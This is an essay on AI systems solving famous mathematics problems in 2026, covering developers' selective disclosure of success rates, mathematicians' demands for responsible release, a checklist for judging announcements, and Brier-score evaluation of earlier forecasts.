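A developer's announcement can be strong evidence that its system solved particular problems, yet useless for estimating how often the system succeeds. If a developer announces ten solutions, it may have tried 100 problems or 1,000. It would have ten solutions to announce either way, so the likelihood ratio between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent success rate is 1, even if every proof is correct.

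### Silence about failures

Readers might still learn something from the number missing from the announcement. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality but stays silent reveals that the quality is low (Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*).

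Suppose five developers have success rates of 40, 10, 5, 2 and 1 per cent. If all stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average of 11.6 per cent, so the developer with 40 per cent does better by publishing. Outsiders know this, so they now assume that a silent developer is one of the other four, whose average is 4.5 per cent. The developers with 10 and 5 per cent then publish too. The average of the last two is 1.5 per cent, so the developer with 2 per cent publishes, and outsiders can infer that the one still silent has 1 per cent. They now know every developer's success rate, even though no one was forced to disclose it.

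OpenAI's behaviour fits the argument loosely. In August it announced ten results without saying how many attempts had failed, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that day, but in October it published the number of attempts. If the rumour of a 2 per cent success rate in August is true, OpenAI withheld that rate and disclosed the higher one of about 9 per cent. But mathematicians had publicly asked for the number of attempts between August and October, so the higher rate may not be why OpenAI published it.

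The argument depends on assumptions that hold only partly here:

- Outsiders must be able to verify what a developer discloses. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it tried 4,000 problems rather than 8,000.
- The developer must have the number. It may not have kept count, and it is unclear whether a run that somebody stopped after an hour is an attempt.
- Disclosure must cost nothing. A list of failures tells rivals which methods not to try and how much computing a company can afford, so a developer with a good success rate may also keep quiet.
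- The audience must draw the conclusion. In laboratory games, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that people were not suspicious enough of players who withheld a number. A developer with a poor success rate can profit from that.

If a developer doesn't disclose a success rate, a reader should assume that it is lower than the announcement makes it seem, but not that it is close to zero.

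### What mathematicians asked for

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the text and the names, which include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. The medallists wrote that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution nearly always came with new ideas that others could study. The medallists complained that companies rush to announce AI solutions without a proper write-up or proper credit to earlier work.

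The medallists also concede in the declaration that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They had no wish to advertise the companies' products, so their statement is better evidence than any company's.

More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they do with the longest human ones. He has a point about history, but the medallists' complaint about haste and missing citations still stands because it doesn't depend on what counts as understanding.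 Timothy Gowers, also a medallist, did not sign and published his reasons.

On 21 September OpenAI announced that its new model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but it did not publish the solutions. It had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment from any AI company for this work and have no power over companies' decisions.

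AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its rules on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other people cannot use. The remaining rules are for companies that continue such testing. The October release came a week later.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did in the October release |
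|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | It refused, and called such tests important. |
| Search the literature, cite related ideas and write readable papers | The papers fell well short. OpenAI promised better ones in future releases. |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | It used its own page on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives. |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | It did not name the model. It gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of the computing used. |
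| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly which ones are formal | 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised more. |
| Explain how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | It gave a total of about 4,000 attempts, but its announcement did not explain the choice. |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | It promised to fund workshops and conferences, without details. |
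| Do not use the results as marketing | This is hard to judge. The announcement added that OpenAI was working to release the model. |

The number of attempts was the most useful thing OpenAI disclosed. But the release left out useful details that would have been easy to include, such as the prompts for the other results, which the company must have had.

Some of the rules are hard to follow together. The group wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but also to search the literature and improve the writing first. A week is very little time to do that for 722 papers.

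The group called the release an important event for mathematics but stressed that its advice was not an endorsement, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The group added that the future of research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was harsher. It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the group while ignoring its central request, and called the release "a demonstration of power". The accusation about the central request is accurate. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign of the group's approval.

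### A checklist for announcements

The table checks two of OpenAI's announcements against the five parts of a breakthrough claim, using what outsiders could learn on the day each was made. The second is the 21 September claim from OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

| Part | What to ask | Navier–Stokes, 8 September | More than 100 problems, 21 September |
|---|---|---|---|
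| Correct | Can outsiders run a formal proof and compare its statement with the problem? | Yes. OpenAI published the Lean proof and named the official versions it settles. | No. There were no proofs to check. |
| New | Have specialists looked for an earlier solution? | Specialists knew the problem was open. The closest rival result was for the Euler equations. | Nobody could look, because OpenAI did not list the problems. |
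| Important | Did somebody outside the company call the problem important before the solution? | Yes. The Clay Institute did in 2000. | Unknown. "Long-standing" was OpenAI's own description. |
| The machine's own work | Who chose the problem and the method, and what help did the system get? | Staff chose the problem, moved agents to it and had ideas passed between groups. Indirect help from the rivals' data was possible. | Unknown |
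| Typical | How many other problems did the system fail to solve, and at what cost? | It solved one of the six open prize problems it tried, with about 10,000 agents and at a cost of millions of dollars. | Unknown |

The first announcement does well on the first three parts, and OpenAI disclosed enough about the other two to show an exceptional effort with human direction. The second leaves every part open. A reader could still have reasoned that OpenAI probably had not made it up, because it had asked prominent mathematicians how to publish the results and an empty claim would have come to light within weeks. The sensible response was to believe the company had something substantial and wait before accepting the number. Fifteen days later, OpenAI published what it counted as about 234 full solutions. The September figure turned out to be modest, though the model had two more weeks to add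 to it.

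## How well did forecasters predict the results of 2026?

Most people who published a forecast expected the Millennium Prize problems to stay open for years or decades. A few people at AI companies named roughly the right year for Navier–Stokes. Scoring all the forecasts fairly is hard because many depended on details such as which company would be first or when a journal would publish the proof.

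### Too early in 1958, too late in 2016

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. The theorem prediction was 28 years late if that result was important enough, or 58 years late if only the famous results of 2026 count. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

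Later researchers erred in the other direction. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would routinely prove, without help, theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and the median answer was about four decades away. In 2023 Grace's team asked about long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, and the typical answer was again decades away.

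### What a Brier score measures

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof followed, so their score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If no one had solved another problem, they would have scored 0.01.

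Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *p*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². The slope of this expression in *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*. But even a forecaster who correctly puts an event's chance at 10 per cent will score 0.81 one time in ten, so one event proves little. If a rival had said 50 per cent, the event would count five to one in favour of the rival's figure. A reader who had thought the superforecasters nine times as likely to have the better figure should still prefer theirs, by nine to five.

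Asking more questions makes it easier to tell which forecasters are better, but even a full season of questions can be too few. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems over one season. The professionals finished slightly ahead, but two equally good teams would have differed by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time.

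Another weakness of the 2026 mathematics forecasts as a test is that nearly all the misses had the same cause. AI improved faster than people expected, so ten misses are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Forecasters had made the same mistake before. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

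### The record

Low forecasts were right for a long time. In November 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI system would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems by July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). By November 2025, they expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. For the Riemann hypothesis, an even chance over 34 years is about 2 per cent a year at a constant rate.

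Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, gave higher odds. In July 2025 they put the chance at 31 per cent in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*. A smaller Manifold market, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, covered a fixed list from Wikipedia. The odds of a solution before 2027 rose from 18 per cent in October 2025 to 29 per cent in April 2026, but only about two dozen people had traded. According to Williams, traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds until Alpöge's announcement.

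The table counts a checked proof as a solution, although some markets may not resolve until a proof is more widely accepted. The last row applies the historical solve rate of 0.63 per cent a year to each of the six problems then open.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Metaculus users | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
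| July 2025 | Manifold traders | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| October 2025 | Manifold traders | AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 18% | Yes | 0.67 |
| January 2026 | Daniel Litt | Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |
| April 2026 | Manifold traders | AI proves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
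| 2026 | Superforecasters | Another Millennium solution by the end of 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Start of 2026 | Historical solve rate | At least one Millennium solution in 2026 | 4% | Yes | 0.93 |

Litt scored better than the superforecasters, but the scores are not comparable because the questions were different. Litt's forecast of 15 per cent over ten years is about 1.6 per cent a year. The word "additional" suggests that the superforecasters answered after the Navier–Stokes solution in September, when at most four months of the year remained. If so, their forecast of 10 per cent implied a much higher annual rate than Litt's.

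### Right about the route, wrong about the date

Litt gave his 15 per cent in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. He expected that within ten years AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously, and that people and AI together would solve at most one. Two were solved within the year, more than he expected. His first prediction may still be technically correct, because an expert guided Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's staff directed the agents that solved Navier–Stokes.

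Litt's reasoning was better than his dates. He thought that a proof should look like André Weil's proof of the analogous hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and that the hard part was making the same steps work for whole numbers. Claude's proof is modeled on Stepanov's later proof of that theorem. Litt also imagined a "weird Lean proof of some hard theorem with no comments", which describes the original Riemann archive well. He wrongly thought that AI could not yet help with the main obstacles, because he had seen no model invent a new technique or make an interesting new definition.

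Litt also lost money on a bet. In March 2025 he bet the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750, so he would break even if his chance of losing was 25 per cent. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI's ten results, although the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI paper. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explains that the models acquired some missing abilities more easily than he expected and turned out not to need others. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he says is "definitely not true".

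### How the wording decides the score

In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* gave OpenAI a 5 per cent chance, which had fallen to 3 per cent by April 2026. Anthropic's model found the first proof, so a 3 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009, which is almost perfect. But a trader could have made that forecast without suspecting that a proof was coming.

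Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires a proof to be published in a prestigious journal. In February 2026 its few traders gave 75 per cent to "no proof", 20 per cent to a collaboration between people and AI, and 3 per cent to AI alone. Because of the publication requirement, "no proof" could win if mathematicians are still struggling to read a proof, even if the theorem is true and the proof has been checked.

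The superforecaster Dan Mayland looked for this kind of detail when he forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The question required recognition by the Clay Institute, which comes at the earliest two years after publication in a suitable outlet. He gave 2 per cent for 2027 because a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by then. He gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2 per cent forecast will probably get a near-perfect score, even though AI solved two of the problems before 2027 began. The outcome for 2030 is still uncertain. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029, but the institute took about seven years to recognise Perelman's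 proof.

### Base rates, trends and inside knowledge

Base rates did worst of the three methods in 2026. They had worked well while the conditions behind them lasted, but the historical record could not show when those conditions would end. A base rate also depends on which record is used. Mayland reasoned that the seven problems had existed for about 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved one of them. This gives one solution in about 700 problem-years, or 0.14 per cent a year for each problem, less than a quarter of the rate since 2000. His estimate is biased downwards because the Clay Institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000.

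Forecasts based on trends in AI ability predicted general competence well. AI Beat's *The 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, after experimenting with GPT-4, predicted in 2023 that AI in 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author" if people used it properly. In early 2026, An predicted in *Forward looking* that AI systems would write research-level proofs better than the median mathematician by the end of the year. An's prediction looks broadly right about the correctness of the proofs, but not about readable writing or proper citation.

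Nobody could predict from trends when a particular problem would be solved. Williams reports that Tao, whose 2023 forecast had been good, later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come around 2050. When Litt's interviewers at Epoch AI suggested that models would soon get nearly everything right on the FrontierMath benchmark, he replied that this had little to do with research. The interviewers were right about the benchmark, and Astra scored 98 per cent on its hardest tier. But they had no way to convert a benchmark score into the chance of solving a famous problem.

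People with inside knowledge came closest on Navier–Stokes. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A solution came about 20 months later, but from OpenAI. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* quotes a podcast in which the founders of the start-up Harmonic guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. In the same conversation, however, they guessed 2028 and 2029 for a first Millennium solution, so quoting only the 2026 guess overstates their foresight.

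Insiders generally have a poor record. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled public predictions about AI, of which one had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies (Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman), who all expected too much too soon. People who always predict rapid progress will seem like good forecasters whenever progress is fast.

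Mayland used inside knowledge more carefully. He asked whether Hassabis was a serious person and how much weight his remark deserved, and said the remark was the biggest influence on his forecast. He gave a 40 per cent chance for 2030, about twice the institute's panel medians of 20.4 per cent for experts and 20.5 per cent for superforecasters. He suspected some of the others had never seen the remark or had given more weight to the Clay Institute's rules.

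By the autumn, forecasters could follow progress on the Riemann hypothesis without inside sources. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked OpenAI's proof that part of the critical strip contains no zeros of the zeta function. One mathematician called the implications "staggering". Häggström (2026) writes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the full proof a month later was still a huge surprise, and not only to habitual sceptics.

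### A forecast for the four problems still open

P versus NP, the Yang–Mills problem, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture remain open. Combining the old and new records gives an estimate of the chance that somebody will publish a correct solution to at least one of them in 2027.

From 2000 to 2025 there was one solution in 159 problem-years. In 2026, up to early December, there were two in about 5.3 problem-years. The difficulty is how much the old record still counts. If each earlier year has a weight *w* relative to 2026, the yearly rate per problem is

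λ = (2 + *w*) / (5.3 + 159*w*),

and the chance of at least one solution among four problems is 1 − exp(−4λ). The last two columns of the table change the rate, first to a quarter because the remaining problems may be harder, and then to double because AI systems may keep improving.

| Weight of earlier years | Yearly rate per problem | Chance for 2027 | At a quarter of the rate | At double the rate |
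|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as 2026) | 1.8% | 7% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 33% | 9% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 69% | 25% | 90% |
| 0 (ignored) | 38% | 78% | 31% | 95% |

The same three solutions can support estimates from 2 to 95 per cent, depending on how much weight the old years get. Giving those years full weight is hard to defend, since no AI system could have solved these problems in 2005, but ignoring them means relying on two solutions in a single year.

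The remaining problems are probably harder. OpenAI's agents tried all six in September and solved the one that looked most promising. Litt had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as the problem with a visible route to a proof. For the Hodge conjecture, he said, "there's just no ideas", and he thought the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture was in a similar state. Adjusting for both harder problems and better AI halves the rate. The chance is then 18 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and 44 per cent with a weight of 0.01, so about 30 per cent is a reasonable forecast.

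Recent success rates give somewhat lower figures. If a system tried each of the four problems once, with the 2.9 per cent success rate that Astra had on Bloom's list, it would have an 11 per cent chance of solving at least one. With the 5.9 per cent rate for full solutions in the October release, the chance would be 22 per cent. Millennium problems are surely harder than the average problem in either collection, but developers would also spend far more on them.

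These calculations treat the problems as independent, which overstates the chance of at least one solution. If each of the four problems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being solved, the chance that at least one is solved is 34 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of a new model that has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving each problem, and that no problem is solved without it. Each problem still has a 10 per cent chance of being solved, but the chance of at least one solution falls to 30 per cent.

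Published forecasts for these problems are older and lower. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to Yang–Mills in May 2052 and to P versus NP in September 2072. If the chance of solving each problem is the same every year, those dates imply a 4 per cent chance that somebody solves at least one of them within a year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, at least one Millennium problem by 2040. All these forecasters answered before AI had solved a Millennium problem. After the Riemann proof, Frank Calegari made a conditional forecast of more results like it, but he gave no probability.
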